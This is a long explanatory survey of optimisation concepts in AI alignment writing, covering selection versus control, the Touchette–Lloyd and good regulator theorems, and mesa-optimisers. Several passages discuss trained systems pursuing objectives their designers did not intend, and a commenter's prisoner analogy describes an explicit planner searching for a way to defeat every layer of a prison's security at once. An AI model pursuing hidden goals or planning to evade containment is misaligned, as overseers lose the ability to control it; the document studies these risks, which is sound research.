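The last candidate is the difference between looking at a process from inside and from outside. When we call a process selection, we mean that it generates options and evaluates them, whereas when we call it control, we are mainly describing how well it does in its surroundings, whatever goes on inside. But either kind of process can be described in either way, and a game-playing program needs both descriptions. People who ask how a trained network will perform on new data are judging a selection process from outside, by its single output. Decision theorists who describe a controller in terms of beliefs, goals and plans are analysing it from inside, even if it has no separate parts that correspond to those words.

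### Selection inside control, and control inside selection

A chess program plays each game once and can't take back a move, so it is a controller. It chooses each move by examining thousands or millions of continuations in a model of the game, so it also uses selection internally. Demski says that using selection inside a controller is the best way we know to make a powerful one.

The two levels can have different scores. Suppose a program has 32 legal moves and picks the one with the highest rating. If there are no ties, this is 5 bits of selection by its own ratings. But if those ratings are poor and the move is really the sixteenth best, the program has achieved only 1 bit in the actual game. Demski compares confusing the two scores to confusing a map with the territory. The program's model limits how good its search can be, but the consequences of a move depend on the real position.

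Many controllers do not search. Demski orders some examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no real sensors or moving parts. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down in any one place, but it achieves difficult things in a difficult environment. A guided missile may also keep a simple model of where its target is and calculate its course from formulas, without comparing alternatives. Demski objects that a definition requiring search excludes the plant and the missile along with the bottle cap. He thinks systems begin to look like agents somewhere before the chess program, but doesn't say where. He suggests that someone could devise a measure of "control power" that gives a bottle cap a very low score and a network of feedback loops a high one.

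Selection also produces controllers. Engineers may train a network to steer a robot by running a huge number of trials in a simulator, and natural selection produced the plant through trials in the real world.

Searching efficiently is, in turn, a control problem, because each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. The search must choose what to evaluate next so that it finds a good option quickly. This choice matters most when each test takes a lot of time or money. An engineer who can run only 20 crash tests would be foolish to choose the designs at random. Bayesian optimisation methods model how good untested options are likely to be and use the model to pick the next test. They may even plan a sequence of tests, which means searching through possible plans in order to control the search. Demski notes that such planning is rarely worth the extra computation at present,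 and most search methods just move towards the best points they can reach immediately, with some randomness added.

### Searching the world or searching a model

John Wentworth thinks Demski's two clusters are real but better described by another distinction. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), he asks whether a process optimises over things in the world or in a model. He puts route planners and people making plans in one group, and thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill in the other.

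His main example is a pile of rocks and a reference weight. The task is to find the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed the reference. One way is to compare each rock with the reference on a balance and discard it if it is heavier. Each remaining rock is then compared with the best rock so far, and the heavier of the two is kept. This is a search in the world. Another way is to weigh every rock on a scale, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons on the numbers. This is a search in a model, and it needs a final step to find the rock that matches the chosen mass.

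A model takes work to build but can serve many tasks, including ones its builder hadn't thought of. A reader pointed out how much work this can save. With 1,000 rocks, the balance method takes between 1,000 and 2,000 weighings for every new reference weight. Sorting the rocks takes about 9,000 comparisons, but each new reference then needs only about 10, so sorting takes less work overall after between five and ten references. But a model also adds new sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may corrupt the spreadsheet, or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end.

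Wentworth's distinction divides cases differently from Demski's. For example, the balance method takes place in the world, but it examines many options and keeps the best.

| | Examines many options | Follows one path |
|---|---|---|
| In a model | A route planner compares roads on a stored map | A simulated thermostat heats a simulated room |
| In the world | A person compares rocks on a balance; natural selection tests organisms | A thermostat heats a room; a missile flies to its target |

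Wentworth prefers his version because he thinks alternatives that didn't happen, and therefore any objective search space, exist only in a model. Natural selection, for example, only ever samples a tiny part of the space of DNA sequences we may describe it as searching. This is a good point about DNA but less convincing for the rocks, since all 1,000 are there on the ground, and the chosen rock's rank among them is a fact about the pile. Another reader objected that a model is physical, so a search in a model is also a search in the world. That is true, but changing a number in a spreadsheet is still different in practice from moving a rock.

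Adam Shimi, in a review posted under *Selection vs Control*, does not use control as a category. He distinguishes internal optimisation (search inside a system) from external optimisation (behaving as an optimising system in Flint's sense). He thinks anything that searches internally is also an optimising system. Another reader disagreed, because a search that relies on a false model may find an excellent plan and achieve nothing outside. Shimi answered that the search still drives the program's own variables towards a target, so the computer is an optimising system even if its surroundings are not. This answer supports his claim only if the system's boundary is drawn around the computer, and people who worry about a powerful AI want to know what it will do beyond that boundary.

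Shimi's pair of terms lets us ask separately what a system contains and what effect it has. But his "external" covers both Demski's missile and a ball in a valley, so it doesn't require the sensing and correcting that are part of "control".

Demski considered calling selection "search", but biologists use that word more broadly. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues describe the essentials of a search as a goal, uncertainty about where it is, and changes of position that adapt to the circumstances, often with a rule for when to stop. By that standard, a bird looking for seeds is searching, even though it flies only one path and may never compare two options.

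### Careers, companies and civilisations

Later writers have applied the distinction to people and institutions. Richard Ngo uses it in *On Goal-Models* (2026) to argue that goals are often more like pictures of how the world should be than like utility functions. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks people can pursue some goals this way when they are close to them, as when the head of a company keeps it growing steadily. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to select a plan.

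This suggests that selection sets the target and control then pursues it. Ngo questions that order, because the standards people use to select plans must come from somewhere. He proposes they come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person".

One commenter objected that, on Demski's account, the student is still controlling, because the student gets only one career. A better example of selection would be a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and enters a competition with the one the coach prefers. The commenter is right that no student tries out six careers. But a student who imagines six plans and compares them is selecting among plans, much as a chess program selects among moves before it plays one. The whole process can therefore involve both selection among plans and control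 of the one career.

*Control vs Selection* extends the idea to civilisation as a whole. It suggests that society mostly changes through control and has no good mechanism for changing through selection. People can compare several blueprints before building a house, or they can start building and alter the house as they go. The post argues that societies nearly always take the second approach. Its title claims that the arrival of artificial general intelligence requires selection, but the author later softens "requires" and says that each approach suits some problems better than others.

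The author offers this as a hypothesis, without confidence, and whether it holds also depends on the institution. The states of a federation can try different laws and copy the one that works best, which resembles selection. But people have to live under the bad laws while they are being tested, just as testing the worse arm of a multi-armed bandit means accepting a lower expected reward. The hypothesis is more plausible for events that happen only once and affect everybody, because there is no other society to experiment on.

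The word "selection" doesn't always have Demski's meaning in this literature. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) contrasts behaviour guided by prediction with behaviour shaped by selection. A hacker breaking into a computer predicts what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without predicting anything. A Connect Four program that searches ahead is predictive in that scheme, but it is selection in Demski's sense because it compares many moves. A reader of the 2026 post doubted that gradient descent is selective at all, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be viewed as choosing, at each point, among all the small steps it could take next. Manheim puts gradient descent somewhere between selection and control because it moves through a space of options, though he classes nearly all its practical uses as selection.

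### Kinds of object or kinds of analysis

Demski suggests that selection and control may be different types of analysis rather than different types of object, though he admits to being somewhat confused about this. One of Hubinger's co-authors agreed with the suggestion in the comments. Other readers went further and described optimisation as a "stance" that people take towards a system. They gave the example of a neural network that has learned to plan. Its neurons aren't labelled as parts of a world model or a planning procedure, and more than one description of them might be useful.

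The bandit is the best evidence for Demski's suggestion. The arms, the payouts and even the 100 pulls can stay the same, but the problem changes from selection to control once the winnings count. Natural selection can also be viewed either way. A biologist explaining the eye can treat millions of years of failed variants as trials and look only at the result. A doctor fighting a virus that keeps mutating around each new drug has to deal with every generation as it comes, and may find it more useful to think of the virus population as something that corrects its course.

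Once people agree on what counts as an option and which results matter, whether a process selects or controls is mostly a factual question. A log of the annealing program's run would list the thousands of routes it constructed and measured, but inspecting a simple heat-seeking missile would not turn up thousands of rejected flights. People disagree about chess programs and careers because they haven't agreed on the options and results. Two labels may also be too few. LessWrong's *Selection vs Control*, a short tag page that Demski last edited in 2021, describes the aim as splitting optimisation into "several analogous-but-distinct concepts".

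Some people hoped the distinction would also predict behaviour. Hubinger's co-author said the focus on internal search rested on an intuition that a selector given very unfamiliar input should still pick something that scores well by its own objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this, since a controller could also work well across a wide range of conditions. The co-author said a distinction based on behaviour alone would be better, because behaviour does the damage, but Hubinger and colleagues had not managed to find one.

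## Feedback: what a controller gains from what it observes

A bottle cap and a thermostat both keep something within narrow limits. The cap does the same thing whatever the water does, while the thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is cold. This suggests adding to the broad definition the condition that a process steers, rather than merely constrains, if what it does depends on the state of the thing it acts on. We can check this from the system's behaviour, without looking for a search inside it.

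Control engineers call a controller open-loop if it acts without observing the state, and closed-loop if it observes the state, perhaps imperfectly, and chooses its action in response. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a throttle and a hand brake as examples of open-loop controllers.

Mutual information measures how closely the action depends on the state. If X is the state before the controller acts and C is the action, then

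I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the state, and H(X|C) is the average entropy that remains once the controller's action is known. If there are four equally likely states and the action reveals which half the state was in, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is always 0 for an open-loop controller.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

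Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what observation can add:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy a closed-loop controller removes, which is the entropy of the state before the controller acts minus the entropy afterwards. ΔH_open is the most entropy any open-loop controller could remove with the same actions, from any starting distribution.

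Suppose a system has four equally likely states, arranged in a ring and numbered 0 to 3, so its state starts with 2 bits of entropy. The controller can only shift the state round the ring by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places.

| What the controller observes | Information in bits | What it does | Possible final states | Entropy removed in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Always makes the same shift | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
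| Which half the state is in | 1 | Shifts by 0 from states 0 and 1, and by 2 from states 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| The exact state | 2 | Shifts the state to 0 | 0 | 2 |

ΔH_open is 0 here. A shift never merges two states, so it can't remove entropy from any starting distribution, and choosing shifts at random can only add entropy. The limit therefore equals the information, and all three controllers reach it.

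A controller can remove less entropy when its sensor makes errors. Suppose there are two equally likely states, the controller can swap them or leave them alone, and its sensor is wrong one time in ten. The sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information about the state. If the controller acts on every reading, the system ends in the wrong state one time in ten. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction equal to the information the sensor supplied.

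The proof starts by grouping the occasions on which the controller chose the same action. Within each group the action is fixed, so the control is open-loop and can reduce entropy by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over the groups gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open, where X′ is the final state. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty about the final state on average, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). Therefore H(X) − H(X′) is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, which is the theorem. For the controller that sees which half of the ring the state is in, H(X′) equals H(X′|C), because both of its groups end up in the same pair of states.

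### How much a bit of observation is worth

The theorem is often summarised as "one bit of observation buys at most one bit of control", which is true only if the comparison is with the best open-loop result from any starting distribution. *Proof Explained* shows why with a game in which a computer holds a hidden five-bit string and a player enters a five-bit string of their own. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match, and one of the other 31 strings at random if they don't.

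Suppose the hidden string is equally likely to be 11111 or 11110. A player who sees the string always wins and reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. A player who guesses is right half the time and raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. One observed bit therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open is 0 in this game. If the hidden string were always the same, a player who saw nothing could enter it every time and keep the entropy at zero.

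*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a milder game, in which a wrong guess doesn't change the hidden string. All 32 strings are equally likely. The player sees the first few bits, copies them and fills in the rest with 1s.

| Bits the player sees | Entropy left | Entropy removed | The theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
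| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

ΔH_open is 1 bit in this game, because a player who always enters 11111 can merge two equally likely strings, 11111 and 00000, into one. Seeing the first bit adds less than a tenth of a bit to the entropy reduction, while seeing the last adds 2.83 bits. The theorem therefore limits the total reduction, but not how much each extra observed bit can add.

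The theorem can also be used to test whether a system is using information. An observer who sees a player remove 2.17 bits can conclude that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The player actually had 4, so this bound is weak, but *Proof Explained* gets a tighter one by changing the starting distribution. If the hidden string always ends in 1, the same player removes 4 bits, and the theorem shows that the player had at least 3.

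Information alone does not prove control. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite string has the most information possible but removes no entropy.

In some systems a controller has to keep observing just to stop entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x) at each step. For some values of r the results are chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. If each available action roughly doubles the range of possible positions, the entropy rises by about 1 bit per step, and the controller must gather at least that much information per step to hold it level. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, r was 3.7825 and the controller made small changes to r whenever x came close to a target of about 0.7355. The controller held x near the target from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned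 as soon as they switched it off.

### Barriers and thermostats

The theorem suggests a candidate for the measure of "control power" that Demski wanted: how much more entropy a controller removes than the best open-loop controller can.

Suppose a knock would spill the water from an open bottle into one of eight equally likely places, raising the entropy of the water's position from 0 to 3 bits. A cap keeps the entropy at 0. But leaving the cap on is an open-loop action, so the cap does no better than the best open-loop result and scores 0, however useful it is.

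Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18 or 20 degrees, and an hour of heating raises it by 2 degrees. If the heater is always off, the room ends at 18 or 20, and if it is always on, the room ends at 20 or 22. Either way, 1 bit of entropy remains. If a thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is at 18, the room ends at 20 in both cases, so the thermostat scores 1 bit.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* makes the same comparison using ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones. The plugs muffle every sound in the same way. The headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it, so their output depends on the sound, and they can let voices through.

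The thermostat's score depends on the room. A real room leaks heat, so a heater left on at constant power brings it to about the same temperature wherever it starts. A thermostat adds little to this in steady weather, so its score comes mainly from responding to changes in the weather. That seems right, because the leak would narrow the range of temperatures even without a thermostat. *Proof Explained* similarly treats ΔH_open as the entropy reduction that the surroundings make available. In the extreme case where every action sends every state to 00000, none of the result should be credited to the controller.

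Touchette and Lloyd's set-up requires a list of actions that the controller could have taken in each state. This excludes the ball in a valley, because the slope has only one push available at each point. The exclusion is less obvious here because the push does depend on the state, going left when the ball is on the right and right when it is on the left. Requiring alternative actions is close to Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent, and it has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide which part of the system is the controller and what else it could have done.

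The program that sets a million bytes of memory to zero scores 0 on this measure because it never has to read the memory first. The score captures dependence on feedback but, like any measure based on entropy alone, it can't measure optimisation without an ordering. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) starts from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem and addresses this problem by considering optimisation with a goal.

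### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), had already set a limit on controllers based on the number of different responses they can make. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then there must be at least D/R outcomes, because with only R responses, at least one must cover D/R or more of the disturbances, each of which leads to a different outcome.

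If the controller of the ring can shift the state only by 0 or 2 places, it can't reduce the four possible starting states to fewer than two final states. This is true even if it observes the exact state, because it has only two responses.

This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. An action chosen from R possibilities can carry at most log₂ R bits of information about the state, so a controller with two actions can use at most 1 bit. If the actions never merge states, it can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. The theorem also implies that a wide choice of actions doesn't help a controller that can't tell which one the situation calls for.

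### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator is a controller that keeps some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and that anyone who designs a regulator therefore has to make a model of the system.

They proved something much more modest. In their set-up, the regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome. Suppose the regulator sometimes makes response a and sometimes response b to the same state. If these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always making the response whose outcome is already more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation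 is unnecessary. A regulator that is optimal and has no unnecessary variation therefore always responds to a given state in the same way.

The "model" is just this rule from states to responses. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has such a rule, but it doesn't contain a description of the room or predict anything. The rule can give the same response in every state if one response always works. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also says that the 1970 paper doesn't clearly state what it shows.

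Later versions of the theorem aim to justify its title. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its surroundings. Wentworth argues that a regulator does have to build an internal model if its information must pass through a bottleneck. For example, someone who has an hour to study a city, and learns only afterwards where to go, can't just memorise the right turn for each corner. If their memory is limited, they do best to remember something like a map.

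Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, redefine what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, its environment and a "good set" of combined states in which things are going well. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of combined states that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then assign to each state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

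Suppose a heater raises the temperature by 1 degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature drops to 20 and off when it rises to 22. At 21 it leaves the switch unchanged. The system then cycles through four combined states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. When the sensor reads 22, the switch moves to "off", which is consistent with the reading but does not preserve the exact temperature.

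This theorem applies to every good regulator in their sense, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, since the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the group of states to use. They also note that the belief map is the chosen group of states in another form. This explains why the theorem holds so widely, and it means that the existence of a model can't distinguish steering from constraint. The thermostat differs from the doorstop because its state changes in response to the room.

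### What one observed bit can unlock

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* (2023), Wentworth conjectured that n bits of observation can add at most n bits of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how much an onlooker could learn about a system's randomly chosen goal from the outcome. A system that can reliably bring about whichever of eight outcomes its goal requires has 3 bits of optimisation on this measure.

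His first example fits the conjecture. The outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. The system can't influence the odds without seeing the bit, but if it sees the bit, it can choose either outcome, so one bit of observation allows one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from a commenter's attempts. A machine outputs any million-bit message, but only for someone who enters the right password, which is 50 random bits. Otherwise it outputs 0. A system that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it achieves roughly a billionth of a bit of optimisation per attempt. A system that knows the password achieves about a million bits.

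There is no absolute limit on how much optimisation one observed bit can add. Suppose a message gets through only with the right one-bit password. A system that guesses the password gets the message through half the time, for an average of about half a million bits of optimisation per attempt. If it sees the password, it gets about a million. Observing one bit therefore adds about half a million bits of optimisation, and a longer message would make the gain arbitrarily large. Wentworth suspects that the gain is still limited relative to what the system could achieve without observing, and that one bit can at most roughly double that amount.

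None of this contradicts Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure how far a controller narrows the outcome, while Wentworth counts how many different outcomes a system can choose between. Someone who always enters the wrong password always gets 0. That outcome has no entropy, so knowing the password can't narrow it, but would let them choose between an enormous number of messages.

The theorem holds even for a lock that lets its user remove entropy. Suppose the machine holds a million random bits, and a 50-bit password allows someone to overwrite them with zeros. Fifty bits of information then let a controller remove a million bits of entropy. But ΔH_open is also a million bits, because it is the largest reduction over all starting distributions, including one in which the password is always the string that an open-loop controller enters. Adding the 50 bits of information gives a limit of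 1,000,050 bits. On this count, the machine provides the ability to erase, and the password only gives access to it.

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a forum user called dr_s tried to disprove Wentworth's answer for a world with reversible laws, but found that it holds, with conditions. The world is a string of bits, and its laws are reversible operations on them. A lock in this world can't overwrite its target, since that would destroy information. It has to swap the target's old contents with bits that someone prepared in advance, which moves the disorder to where those bits were. The lock's user also has to know the rules that make it work. Written out in full, those rules take more bits than the lock lets the user control, though regular rules can have a much shorter description.

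A commenter objected that a switch which opens or closes many doors at once only chooses between two states of the world, so whoever built it did nearly all the optimising. The reply was that Wentworth's machine is more like a separate switch for every door, all behind one password. That answers the objection about the number of states, but the commenter is right that the builder did nearly all the optimising. A thief can empty a bank account with a stolen password only because other people have already set up the bank, the account and the rule that the password opens it.

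## Optimisation as internal search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A designer who compares several ways to close a bottle meets this definition. Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to distinguish things that people optimise from things that are themselves optimisers. The cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search through alternatives or score them.

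Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one of them is an optimiser. Suppose two programs always make the same perfect moves at noughts and crosses. The first is an optimiser because it tries every continuation and scores the final positions, while the second is not because it only looks up each move in a list.

### Optimisers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues defined optimisation by a system's internal mechanism because they were worried about what training might produce. Gradient descent is an optimiser by their definition, since it searches for neural network parameters that give a low error. The resulting network usually isn't an optimiser, and an image classifier, for instance, generally labels pictures without searching. But training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. They call such a network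 a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser produced by another optimisation process. The process that produced it, here gradient descent, is the base optimiser.

Programmers write the base optimiser's objective, but the mesa-optimiser's objective comes from training, which keeps whatever internal objective gave good results on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as an analogy for this. Evolution favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who plan for other things, sometimes including a life without children.

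"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so training doesn't favour either objective. Suppose someone then moves the agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it has only memorised turns, it will get lost. If it searches for routes to red things, it will still plan well, but for the wrong objective, and will reach a red object instead of the door.

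One could instead infer an objective from what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective. They say even a brick arguably has one, which is to do whatever it does. This is as empty as ranking HTT top because the coins have already landed that way. They expect a system that searches to have a more meaningful behavioural objective, because it chooses actions by scoring options against a single standard. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

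### When search is worth building

Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, so training has no reason to produce a search for it. Hubinger and colleagues think search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, because it can work out an action for the case at hand. Their toy model gives training a budget of P bits of optimisation. The world contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different rules. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in any situation, and it divides the rest of the budget among rules for the N situations. Each situation then receives

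(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this as large as possible.

The model does not specify the function f. Suppose, for example, that P is 100 and f(x) = x², so building stronger searches takes more and more of P. The strongest search that can be built then contributes 10 bits.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from search | Bits from rules | Total | Total with rules alone |
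|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search is barely useful when there is only one kind of situation, but it takes up the whole budget when there are 20 or more. Search has less of an advantage in practice than in the model, however, because real situations overlap and one rule can often work for many of them.

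Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in one long maze may take more space than a general procedure for finding paths. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only that one maze.

Other pressures make training less likely to produce search. Search takes time to run, so a limit on running time favours rules already worked out during training. Gradient descent also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one performs no better than none at all.

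### Systems the definition leaves out

This definition covers only selection, as Demski objected in *Selection vs Control*. He thought a controller without search could still be badly misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

Matthew Barnett describes such a failure in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). A network plays a maze game with chests and keys, in which going to the nearest key is a good way to earn the reward. It can do this by following a wall until it sees a key, then moving towards it. In a maze with many keys and very few chests, the same rules would make it collect keys it had no use for. This closely resembles the red-door failure, but it involves no search. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalisation", for cases where a trained system does something so bad in use that people would prefer it to fail completely.

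His example weakens the claim that only an explicit objective can go wrong in this way. A system that follows a set of rules can also competently pursue the wrong thing, as long as the rules still work in the new setting. When they don't, a search has the advantage because it may find a way round an obstacle that never came up in training.

Barnett also argues that humans fail the definition, even though they are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimisers. He says people usually consider at most three or four options. Picking one of four takes only 2 bits, and whatever suggested those four had already ruled out nearly everything else the person could have done. He also doubts that the brain scores the options against an explicit objective, meaning one that somebody could easily extract. A commenter asked why an objective stored in the connections between neurons shouldn't count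 as explicit.

Another commenter replied with a story about prisoners. Carol would walk out through an open door but never looks for one. Bob lives as she does for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, all five will fail by chance only once in 100,000. That is enough to hold Carol, but Bob can look for a plan that defeats every layer at once. So it matters to the prison's architect whether any substantial part of a prisoner's behaviour comes from explicit planning, even if most of it doesn't. The story is a good answer to the point about humans, who do sometimes compare plans, but it doesn't answer the point about the network that collects keys.

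Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the standard that selected it. That claim doesn't require the system to perform a search. Another participant thought that readers of the 2019 paper worry too much about systems with an explicit search, world model and utility function, and should worry about any system that it makes sense to describe as pursuing the wrong goal. On that view, tests of behaviour alone may be enough.

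The term "mesa-optimiser" also leaves out some systems that do search. Steven Byrnes describes a "steered optimiser", in which programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves. A separate part steers the algorithm towards the right goals by sending it rewards as it runs. He thinks the human brain works roughly like this. Someone who loves a new food acquires the goal of eating it again, and may work out a plan to buy it at a different shop. No base optimiser has to discover a steered optimiser's planning algorithm, but the planner can still acquire goals its designers didn't want.

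### What counts as a search

The definition also depends on two terms that are hard to define, "search" and "explicitly represented". *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) first applies Flint's definition to the computation inside a network. An image classifier takes a huge range of pictures and reduces each one, layer by layer, to a single label. It moves towards a small target set, but hardly anyone means this by internal optimisation. The paper then lists cases that most people would call search, such as the tree search in a chess engine, and disputed cases, such as natural selection and gradient descent.

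In the clear cases of internal search, a system generates candidate solutions and scores them. People often search instead for constraints that a solution must meet. For most destinations, someone planning a long trip can work out that they need a flight and a way to get to the airport before comparing complete itineraries. A chess player may look for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. A researcher who looked inside a network only for complete candidate plans would miss this kind of search.

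NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a part that holds the target separately from the machinery that pursues it. A general-purpose search must take its target as an input, so changing that input should redirect the whole search. This would be the internal counterpart of Flint's retargetability. NicholasKees and janus don't know what form such a target would take in a trained network.

They also give reasons to doubt that transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain much search. In one pass through a transformer, information goes through a fixed number of layers and never returns to an earlier one. If a search needs to score options five times in a row, training has to build the scoring procedure separately in five places. That limit applies to a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use its earlier words in many later passes, and some of its search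 may be visible in the text.

In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), Hudson tries to define search in a way that covers every reasonable case. Some searches generate many options and discard the bad ones, gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option, and a binary search starts with all the options and removes half at a time. To cover all of these, the definition requires only that a process start with some sets of options, keep producing new sets from them and end with one action. Under this definition, one could even say that a thermostat searches over the options "up" and "down". Hudson calls the definition "useless" for finding search in a network.

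Hudson proposes looking for smaller steps, such as generating, scoring, comparing or merging options. These are easier to define, and finding several of them would be good evidence of a search. But the search might have no consistent overall goal, and then finding it would not reveal what the system was optimising for. This is a serious problem for Hubinger's definition, because the main reason to look for a mesa-optimiser is to learn its objective.

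### The agent structure problem

A system's performance might show that it must contain search, even if nobody can define search well enough to look for it. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes this idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Garrabrant wrote about the conjecture in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

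In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair treats agent-like behaviour as optimisation across a wide range of environments. His working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that determines which result is best. A system built this way would be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

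The standard counterexample is a lookup table with a row for every possible sequence of observations, where each row gives the next action. For any system that performs well over a limited time, some table would produce exactly the same actions without a world model, a planner or values. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that a model which learns the right output separately for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser.

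Even with only two possible observations at each step, such a table would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, rows for the hundredth step alone. Altair therefore proposes considering only systems whose descriptions are below a certain length. A compressed version of the table might meet this limit, but it would need some structure to produce so much behaviour from so short a description. Testing the systems in a larger class of environments would also filter out fixed tables, which would run out of rows.

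Neither filter guarantees a search. Altair's example is mazes without loops. There are infinitely many, but a short program that always follows the left-hand wall gets through every one. The environments therefore have to vary enough that simple rules like this fail, and he doesn't yet have an exact condition for that.

The theorem Altair hopes for would take a system's description length, running time and performance, and give the least amount of agent structure it must have. That amount should rise as the system runs for longer, comes closer to ideal performance and has a shorter description. The limit on description length can't be too strict, because a ten-line program is limited in what it can do, and no system would be both short enough and capable enough for the theorem to cover. Altair and six teammates worked on the problem in early 2024 but didn't reach a theorem, or even a conjecture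 precise enough to prove. He says a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

Another difficulty is that the search may have happened before the system acts. Whatever fills in a lookup table, for example, might search for the best action in every case. Good performance could then be evidence that a search took place somewhere, without showing that one is still going on inside the system.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

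Researchers have also looked directly for search. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. As NicholasKees and janus point out, a probe for king safety in chess might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Researchers therefore also change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

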